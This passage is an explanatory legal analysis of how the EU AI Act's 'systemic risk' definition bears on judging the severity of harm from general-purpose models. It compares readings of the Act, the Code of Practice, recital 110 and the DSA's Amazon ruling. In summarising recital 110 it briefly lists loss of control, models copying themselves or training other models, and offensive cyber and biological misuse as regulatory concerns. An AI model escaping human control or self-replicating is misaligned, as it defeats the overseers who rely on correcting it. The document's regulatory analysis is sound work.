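# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act as a measure of how severe AI harm is

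## What the AI Act covers and how it describes harm

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages, the last of them in August 2028. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies that develop the most capable of these models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which is roughly the danger that a model's advanced abilities will cause large-scale harm in the EU. The term has separate meanings in banking supervision and in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act does not tie the term to a number of deaths or an amount of damage, so the people who make or check these assessments have to judge the severity of a harm by other means.

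Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, down to uses with minimal or no risk. A different chapter covers models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law treats systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Despite their similar names, a "high-risk" system and a model "with systemic risk" are separate legal categories. The rules on models already apply, while the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

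### Models, providers and the AI Office

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can do many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other products. Generality is hard to test, so the Commission's guidelines add a practical criterion. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of a Commission release from August 2025, gives this criterion as more than 10^23 floating-point operations of training and the ability to generate language. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.

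The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. It can be based anywhere, according to a Q&A from the European Commission. Firms that adapt someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models.

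The definition exempts models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before market release. But according to the same FAQ, it includes models used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product for third parties or affect people's rights in the Union. For this reason, Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model they never release publicly may still fall under the Act.

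The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. These include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

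### How a model comes to have "systemic risk"

Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models carry the extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify.

One way a general-purpose model can qualify as posing systemic risk is by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators are to establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under Article 51(2), a model is also presumed to have such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

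The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and the model's access to tools. The Commission can also designate a model if the provider should have notified it of the model but did not. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current.

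High-impact capabilities are judged against the best current models, but the 10^25 compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. If it doesn't change, the presumption will cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls for one from experts and EU governments.

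Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities, or by impact equivalent to them, and requires no estimate of how much harm the model would do. A model therefore receives the label "with systemic risk" before its provider has completed the assessment that the label triggers. This order matters more to an assessor than the exact figure, because it means the label is not evidence that any particular harm is likely or severe.

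### What the provider must then do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy (with some relief for open-source models). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four more for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider must document the results.
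- They assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", along with the sources of those risks.
- They track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack and theft.

Of the duties in Article 55, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the one that requires a judgement of severity. It covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing or using it, so a provider may have to assess harms before anyone outside the company has used the model. The article does not set a method for the assessment, a scale for grading harm or a level at which a risk becomes acceptable.

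### The Code of Practice

Much of the missing method is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter unless the text refers to all three. Its signatories commit to write a safety framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report before releasing a model.

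The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not replace the duties in the Act itself, as Kroet (2025) pointed out when the first companies signed. The Code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard gives providers that meet it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the regulator starts by assuming they have met the legal duties the standard covers. The difference is theoretical for now, since the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

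Signatories get a simpler relationship with the regulator. In its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission promises that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for instance through a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that signatories could expect smaller fines. Even a company that doesn't sign will probably have to show how its own method compares with the Code's approach to harm.

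Kroet counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. The Commission's September 2026 list named 21 signatories to all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and was still absent from the list a year later. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers of some of the strongest models with freely downloadable weights, were also absent. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

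### Probability, severity and the missing number

Under Article 3(2), risk combines how probable a harm is with its severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it happened. A model could score high on probability and low on severity, or the reverse, so an assessment has to address both.

Article 3(2) does not specify how to combine the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers often multiply the two. By that method, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people equals a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that kills 100, because each comes to ten expected deaths. But multiplication only works when severity can be measured in units, such as deaths or euros. There is no agreed unit for a manipulated election or for the loss of privacy by millions of people, and the 70 definitions now in Article 3 include none for "harm" or "severity".

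The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) builds on this one. It covers a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' "reach" or because of negative effects, whether they have already happened or are "reasonably foreseeable", on any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The risk or its effects must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products and services that other companies build on it. Each of these phrases raises questions of interpretation. The definition contains no number and indicates size only through the words "significant", "at scale" and "as a whole".

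This is still the law after the 2026 amendments. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. In Article 3, it only reworded "safety component" and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies. It did not amend Articles 51 to 55. Comparing the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which predates the Omnibus, with the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* confirms that points 2 and 65 are unchanged.

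The Omnibus did affect the Code by removing the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a formal implementing act. The Commission must still publish an assessment of their adequacy. The reason, given in a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law), is that the codes have "limited legal effect". However, Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code.

The AI Act has scope thresholds, which help decide which models a rule covers, but no harm threshold. Its figure of 10^25 operations, for example, is a scope threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. A harm threshold would be a number of deaths or injuries, or a sum of damage, above which a harm counts as catastrophic. Some American statutes use death counts this way. Computing power is at best a rough sign of what a model can do, and using twice as much in training does not by itself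 make a model twice as dangerous.

Two other definitions in Article 3 come closer to a count of harm. A "serious incident" under Article 3(49) includes the death of a person. A single death is enough to trigger a report, so the clause does not separate catastrophes from smaller harms. "Widespread infringement" under Article 3(61) includes certain breaches that the same operator commits in at least three member states at once. The drafters could evidently put a number on breadth, but they put none in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk.

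Article 3(65) names the protected interests but gives no numerical measure of harm to them. Suppose tests of a new model reveal two problems. The model gives slightly better help than existing sources to someone who wants to make a pathogen; an attack is improbable but could kill thousands. It also gives millions of users subtly slanted answers about elections, which is nearly certain to continue but will probably kill nobody. Both problems bear on protected interests, and the provider has to explain to the AI Office how serious it considers each one. A rule that counted only deaths would allow the assessor to set the slanted answers aside.

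## Testing whether a risk meets the legal definition

Helping someone make a pathogen and giving slanted answers about elections both bear on interests that Article 3(65) protects, but that alone does not make either a systemic risk. Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, breaks the definition into three "essential characteristics". The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to propagate at scale across the value chain. Other features, such as how quickly a harm occurs and whether it can be reversed, count only as "contributing".

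The checklist repeats the Act's wording, so it does not settle what the Act means. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Christoph Winter, who edits a scholarly commentary on these rules, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions allow "more than one reasonable interpretation". An assessor therefore has to choose an interpretation, and should know which risks would be classified differently if the regulator chose another.

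### Specific to high-impact capabilities

The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "specific". High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, yet nearly every harm people fear from these models can also come from older or weaker ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three ways to read the word, which can be called the category, level and presence readings.

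Under the category reading, a whole type of harm, such as cyberattack or bioterrorism, meets the definition only if it occurs solely with the most advanced models, and hardly any type would. Older models can already help with disinformation and some cyberattacks, so the law would not cover those categories, no matter how much better new models were at them. Even the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess might not qualify, so lawmakers are unlikely to have meant this.

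Under the level reading, an existing type of harm can qualify if the amount of risk is new. The assessor combines the probability and severity of a concrete risk, then compares the result for frontier models with the result for less advanced ones. If the frontier result is significantly higher, the risk is specific to frontier models. In Hacker and colleagues' example, an older model may give an attacker some help with a chemical or biological weapon, but the risk qualifies if a frontier model gives much more.

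The presence reading is the broadest, because it requires only that a frontier model have the capability, even if other models have it too. Writing text and generating images would then count as high-impact capabilities, and harms such as discrimination and false statements could qualify as systemic risks without any comparison between models.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the level reading prevails. It fits Article 3(2), which makes risk a matter of degree, and recital 110, which describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's capabilities. The presence reading fits badly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute. Those tests would have little purpose if any chatbot's ability to write were enough. The Commission's guidelines also support the level reading, because a provider can show that its model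 poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks frontier capabilities. Hacker and colleagues also rely on the Code's list of relevant capabilities, which they consider narrow. This is their weakest argument, since the list includes fairly ordinary abilities such as using tools and handling images and audio.

The level reading can exclude harms that are close to certain and affect many people. Suppose that an attack would kill 5,000 people, and that a new model raises its yearly probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 0.05 to 0.5 a year, and the tenfold increase makes the risk specific to the new model. Now suppose that employers would almost certainly turn away 20,000 qualified applicants a year by mistake, whether they used the old model or the new one. That harm fails the test because it is the same for both models. Hacker and colleagues accept that the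 law implies this result, but they object to it. They point out that image models far from the frontier have produced sexualised deepfakes, a severe harm that a comparison with frontier models may leave out.

An assessor who adopts the level reading still has to decide what to compare the model with. The definition includes neither a baseline nor a minimum size for the increase. A provider will usually find a smaller increase if it compares its new model with its own release from six months earlier than if it uses one from two years earlier.

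The European Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as capabilities grow. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" because a model can lose its status when a rival releases a better one, even though its own risks and uses have not changed. When progress slows and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which of them are the "most advanced".

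The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code relied on the definition being this narrow. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they say they wrote the Safety and Security chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the core of the definition concerns risks specific to capabilities at or beyond the frontier. In July 2025, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier to contest, or state that it would enforce the duties only for frontier risks. The chairs' assumption has no legal force, but if the Commission applied the Code to every model above the threshold, some companies would have to follow procedures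 that were not designed for them.

This condition fits poorly with the rules on classification. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. But Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to frontier capabilities, so on a strict reading, the provider of such a model would have to assess systemic risks that the model cannot pose. A European Commission Q&A avoids the problem by describing systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. This is a sensible fix, but Article 3(65) does not mention equivalent impact.

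Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. In its view, the model still poses the risks, and safeguards belong to the later work of reducing them. The provider's duties also continue while the Commission considers the argument. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, argue that frontier capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the "systemic risk" label, and they imagine a frontier model with guardrails so good that it poses no such risk. By the Commission's logic, an assessor should apply the "specific" test to what the model can do before safeguards.

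### Trying the test on discrimination and false statements

Hacker and colleagues apply the definition to large-scale discrimination and conclude that it qualifies, though the evidence they cite is mixed. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. Another study they cite found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that greater scale does not guarantee fairness.

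Since these findings do not show a clear increase at the frontier, Hacker and colleagues also argue that companies use advanced models in more settings and users trust them more, so the same degree of bias does more damage. This is plausible, but it shifts the argument from capability to reach, which Article 3(65) covers in a different clause. A cheap older model inside thousands of recruitment tools could do as much harm. The argument is stronger when a new capability itself changes how people use the model. For example, if a model can run a whole hiring process unaided and employers let it make decisions that they used to make themselves, the extra discrimination does come from a frontier capability.

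Hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence, is harder to fit within the legal definition. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are out of date, but if newer models make fewer errors, the errors are not specific to the most advanced models. However, an advanced model's errors may be more persuasive, because its prose is better and its sources look right. If an old model makes 40 false statements in 1,000 answers and readers act on a fifth of them, while a new model makes 20 and readers act on three-fifths, the number of harmful results rises from 8 to 12 although the error rate has halved. A provider could measure this, but few would do so unprompted, and Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk. The Code lists the tendency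 to hallucinate among the possible *sources* of systemic risk, which is weaker than listing it as a risk.

Under the level reading, the slanted election answers from the earlier example are also excluded if older models gave the same slant to the same number of people, however many voters that affects. The provider has to assess the slant as a systemic risk only if the new model slants its answers more, persuades people better, or otherwise makes the harm significantly worse. The pathogen example meets the definition more easily because the test results usually include a comparison with weaker models.

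### Significant impact on the Union market

A risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. Under Article 3(65), that impact can come from either the models' reach or negative effects on any of the five protected interests, from public health to society as a whole.

Taken literally, the "or" means that a widely used model could pose a systemic risk without harming any of the five listed interests. Wide use alone would not be enough, because Article 3(2) defines "risk" in terms of harm, but that harm could be purely commercial. Suppose a popular coding model puts the same flaw into the accounting software of thousands of firms, which then cannot send invoices for a week. The model's reach causes a large market impact, although nobody's safety or rights suffer. The risk could qualify as systemic if the flaw also came from a frontier capability.

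The Code gives reach a smaller role. It sorts risks by the five interests, has no category for reach alone, and lists reach among the contributing characteristics that make a risk more systemic. An assessor following the Code would therefore start from a harm and use reach to judge its size. This method is safer, but it may leave out a few risks that the Act's wording covers. The accounting failure might still count as a risk to society, because the Code names economic security as an example of what a provider should consider.

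Harms to fundamental rights may not meet the definition of systemic risk, because it makes market impact the main requirement and treats an effect on rights as one possible cause of that impact. A provider could therefore admit that its model violates people's privacy on a large scale and still argue that this has little effect on the market.

Whether that argument works depends on what "Union market" means. On a narrow reading, it refers to economic and commercial interests. Hacker and colleagues trace this reading to the Act's roots in product-safety law and to its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. They prefer a broad reading, in which the market includes the legal order that makes it possible. Fundamental rights are part of that order, so a serious attack on them is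 also an impact on the market. They support this reading by citing the Act's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights and its many rules on matters that have little to do with trade.

A weakness of the broad reading is that it makes the market condition almost redundant. If every serious effect on rights is also an effect on the market, lawmakers could have left the words out. Hacker and colleagues concede that the text is not conclusive and that a provider or regulator must show a separate market impact. They want the EU to delete the phrase and, until then, to explain in guidelines or a new recital that it does not mean a purely economic effect.

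Other evidence still favours the broad reading. The DSA rests on the same treaty article and has no market condition, so the legal basis does not require a narrow reading. Recital 110 describes systemic risks without mentioning the market, and the Commission's Q&A refers only to "large-scale harm". The guidelines repeat the market condition when they quote the definition, but do not explain it.

For many harms, the choice between the narrow and broad readings makes little practical difference, because a large violation of rights usually has economic effects too. Biased hiring software keeps people out of jobs they would do well, and biased credit scoring keeps capital from people who would repay it. An assessor who documents such effects can satisfy either reading. The election example is harder, because connecting slightly slanted answers with a loss of trade would take a long and speculative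 argument. A provider might drop the risk at this point under the narrow reading, but would keep it under the broad one, which fits better with the Act's aim of protecting democracy.

### Able to spread across the value chain

The last condition concerns how an effect spreads. Hacker and colleagues describe this spread as vertical, meaning that a flaw passes from the model into the services other companies build on it. A biased language model can distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once if software in all three areas depends on it. The DSA's platform rules deal more with horizontal spread from user to user. A single false statement about one person, such as ChatGPT's claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder, may do grave harm without becoming systemic.

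Most commercial models pass this test easily, because Article 3(65) requires only that the spread *can* happen. Even an unreleased model could pass, since a later release or a theft would let others build on it. The Code counts vulnerability to theft as a source of systemic risk.

The Act is less clear about what has to spread, because the words "that can be propagated" might refer to the risk, the negative effects or the market impact. The Code applies them to the impact. This reading suits biased software but fits biological weapons badly. One person with access to one chatbot may be enough for an attack, and the damage then spreads by infection, not through the value chain. The dangerous ability does pass along the value chain, since every product built on the model may inherit it. The Code still lists biological attack as a specified systemic risk, so its drafters evidently did not apply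 the condition strictly. An assessor would struggle to justify using the condition to rule out such an attack.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, finds a gap at this stage. The Act places the systemic-risk duties on the model's provider, but harm often appears only after someone has built the model into a product. Companies that build general-purpose products on the model mostly have transparency duties, unless the product falls into a high-risk category. The provider must therefore foresee harms in products that it does not control and may know little about.

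### What recital 110 adds

Recital 110 of the Act explains systemic risk. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but cannot override its articles. The full text, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, begins with a non-exhaustive list of negative effects: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

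According to the recital, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life. It also depends on misuse and on the model's reliability, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools. Other factors include new or combined types of input and output, how the provider releases the model, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

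Finally, the recital lists concerns that "international approaches" have identified so far:

- deliberate misuse, and unintended loss of control when a model does not follow human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- the effects of interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
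- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies;
- disinformation and harm to privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction with considerable negative effects.

The recital lists both discrimination and false content, which helps the case for including them. But they must still meet the "specific" condition, and the statement that risk increases with capabilities is one of the main supports for the level reading. The fairest conclusion is that a provider cannot dismiss discrimination as the wrong *kind* of harm and has to compare its model with weaker ones and explain the result.

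The chain-reaction item is the only one on the list that indicates a size, and it is the closest the Act comes to specifying one. According to the recital, the effects could reach up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", where "domain activity" presumably means a field such as banking or hospital care. This gives no usable threshold, because cities range from a few thousand inhabitants to several million, and a community might be a village or all the members of a religion. The words "up to" also describe how far the effects might go without setting a minimum.

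An assessor can still compare a risk with the passage. If a plausible failure would shut down a whole city's hospitals, the provider will struggle to argue that the harm is too small to be systemic. A harm that affects less than a whole city may also qualify.

### A model that never reaches the test

Article 3(65) covers only the risks of *general-purpose* AI models, so a model outside that category is exempt from the systemic-risk rules however dangerous it is. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that this has happened with ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version.

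Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They describe these judgements as subjective and acknowledge that other researchers doubt today's biological tools add much real-world risk. Their legal argument does not depend on who is right, because the legal difficulty with ESM3 arises before harm is measured.

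The Act requires "significant generality" but does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest version of the protein model ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Recital 99, however, gives text, audio, images and video as its examples of the content such models generate. Qureshi and colleagues estimate that ESM3's training took about 10^24 operations, enough to meet the compute part of the European Commission's indicative test. But the test also requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates protein sequences and structures. The Commission's guidelines also give a specialised model of "physical systems" as an example of a model outside the definition.

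ESM3 is also below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. This is a smaller obstacle, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But it can designate only general-purpose models. To treat ESM3 as one, it could rely on an exception in its guidelines for models that fail the language test but still show significant generality. Otherwise, a chatbot that gives a little help with a pathogen can fall under the systemic-risk rules while a specialised tool that gives more help does not.

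### The case for and against a vague definition

Lawmakers had good reasons to avoid a precise definition. The Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process. A closed list of harms from that time would probably have missed some of today's. Numerical limits can also become outdated, as the compute threshold already shows. A law that fixes the science of its day can even end up enforcing a mistake. Carey, who is critical of the definition, gives a fisheries example that illustrates this problem. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later questioned the policy because removing the large fish left a poorer genetic stock.

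An open definition also allows for harms that are hard to count. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its terms according to their purpose and apply the precautionary principle where scientific data are too limited for a full assessment.

One objection to the definition is that it leaves too many decisions to the companies the Act regulates. Carey argues that "systemic risk" stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and that the Act makes this uncertainty permanent instead of resolving it. He calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive because it measures the best models against the best models. He also expects developers, who have most of the expertise, to concentrate on risks they can quantify technically. Carey was writing about drafts of the Code. The final version gives providers more direction but still leaves much of the judgement to them.

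Karathanasis makes a related criticism in a 2025 paper, summarised in the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. He finds the wording of Article 3(65) unclear and repetitive, with "high-impact" describing the capabilities and "significant impact" the consequences. Readers can therefore disagree about where the risk comes from and how far its effects must extend. He worries that providers will exploit this, for instance by accepting that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic. The Code addresses the problem by requiring signatories to resolve doubts about its list of risks "in good faith", with reference to probability, severity and the legal definition. That helps when a provider is honest, but it gives the AI Office little basis for challenging a provider that defends a convenient reading well.

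An open list of harms is reasonable because nobody can list every future harm. That reason does not justify leaving the term "specific" vague. The main uncertainties there are which weaker model to use for comparison and how large a difference counts. The Commission could answer both questions in its guidelines without amending the Act, and could revise the answers as models improve.

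## Judging scale: what "systemic" means and how reach is measured

Comparing a frontier model with weaker ones shows whether it adds to a risk, but not whether the risk is large enough to be systemic. EU banking law and platform regulation both used "systemic" before the AI Act, but with different meanings. An assessor who borrows the banking meaning will look for connections between firms, while one who borrows the platform meaning will mostly count people.

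### Banking: failures that spread

The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Its founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. In *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (2003), the economists George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott describe it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts.

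The best-known way this happens is contagion. Suppose Bank A fails while it owes €8 billion to Bank B, which has only €5 billion of capital to absorb losses. Bank B then fails too, and its own creditors lose money. The damage depends less on how big Bank A was than on who had lent to it. Kaufman and Scott also describe how trouble can spread between banks that haven't lent to each other. If one bank fails because of bad property loans, depositors may withdraw their money from other banks that hold similar loans.

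If the AI Act used "systemic" in this sense, the failure of a little-known model inside a payment network might easily count as systemic, while harm to 30 million unconnected people might not.

### Online platforms: 45 million users and a list of harms

The DSA bases its systemic-risk duties on size. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the press summary *DSA* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Once the Commission designates a service as "very large", the company must assess its systemic risks, reduce them and pay for an independent audit, among other things. The latest additions, in August 2026, were Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI now has to assess "systemic risk"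 under two EU laws that use the term differently.

The DSA has no general definition of the term. Instead, Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content, including the sale of illegal products;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
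- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Much of the DSA's list of systemic risks overlaps with the interests that Article 3(65) of the AI Act protects, but the list does not mention advanced capabilities or a value chain. The threshold of 45 million users only determines which services are in scope, and the DSA has separate criteria for how severe a risk is.

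### Amazon's challenge

In February 2023, Amazon reported that its online store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and in April the Commission designated the store as a very large platform. Amazon did not dispute the number. It asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, to annul the designation, arguing that the rule behind it violated fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The court dismissed the whole action in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* on 19 November 2025.

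Amazon argued, among other things, that online marketplaces could not pose systemic risk because they do not form a system. Banks form a global system because their businesses interconnect, it said, but marketplaces do not depend on each other or on social networks, and trouble at one does not spread to the rest.

The Court answered in paragraph 70 that the DSA targets dangers for society at large that "could affect a significant part of the population" of the EU, not risks that marketplaces pose as parts of a "system". Marketplaces can therefore cause systemic risks even if they are not connected to each other.

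The Court emphasized the word "could" in its response to Amazon, which had argued that large marketplaces guard their reputations and that illegal goods are more common on small ones. The Court replied that even if a platform's checks have worked well so far, it may still expose many people to illegal content in the future, as long as it keeps its 45 million users. The European Commission similarly refuses to accept safeguards as proof that an AI model poses no systemic risk.

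In paragraph 146, the Court agreed with lawmakers that risks from the largest marketplaces differ in "scale and impact" from those of smaller ones. A hypothetical example shows why Amazon's point about small marketplaces did not help it. If 2% of a marketplace's 1 million users come across illegal goods, 20,000 people are exposed, whereas a rate of only 0.1% on a marketplace with 45 million users exposes 45,000.

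Amazon also objected that the threshold misses platforms that operate in one country. Such a platform could reach much of that country's population, and threaten its elections, with far fewer than 45 million users. Even a service that everyone in Portugal used would fall far short. The Court replied that such platforms are less likely to create systemic risks at EU level, and that the EU has its own democratic process. That is a fair reading of a law about EU-wide risk, but it doesn't address the risk to a small member state.

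The judgment is a limited guide to severity. Lawmakers have broad discretion in complex economic and social matters, so the General Court asked only whether they had made a manifest error. It found that lawmakers could reasonably expect large marketplaces to cause systemic risks. It did not measure any harm from Amazon's store, and the only figure it gave for "a significant part" of the population was the DSA's own 10%.

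Two legal scholars disagree about how much the ruling changed. In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo reads it as settling that the word refers to how widely a risk's effects reach rather than where the risk comes from. On his reading, connections between companies now matter only if they increase the scale and impact of a harm, and the DSA's concept of systemic risk has moved away from the one used in finance. Stanescu (2026), whose earlier paper Palumbo had criticised, thinks this goes too far. In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, he accepts that a systemic risk no longer requires connected institutions, but argues that the DSA still resembles banking supervision in other ways, because it puts heavier duties on the largest firms, acts before harm occurs and leaves the authorities wide discretion.

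The disagreement matters little for grading a harm, because both scholars accept that the number of people a risk could affect can make it systemic, even without contagion between firms. Stanescu's comparison concerns the style of supervision and would matter more to a company considering challenging the rules in court.

The ruling is not final. Tar (2026) reported in February, in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, that Amazon has appealed to the Court of Justice. The Commission has appealed too, although it won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use a "plea of illegality", a challenge to a general law made while contesting a decision that applies it. If the Commission succeeds, the Court of Justice might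 never rule on what "systemic" means, and paragraph 70 would lose much of its authority. Peers's list of cases, last updated on 18 October 2026, records no judgment in either appeal. An appeal by the fashion retailer Zalando over its own designation is also pending.

### How far the ruling carries over to the AI Act

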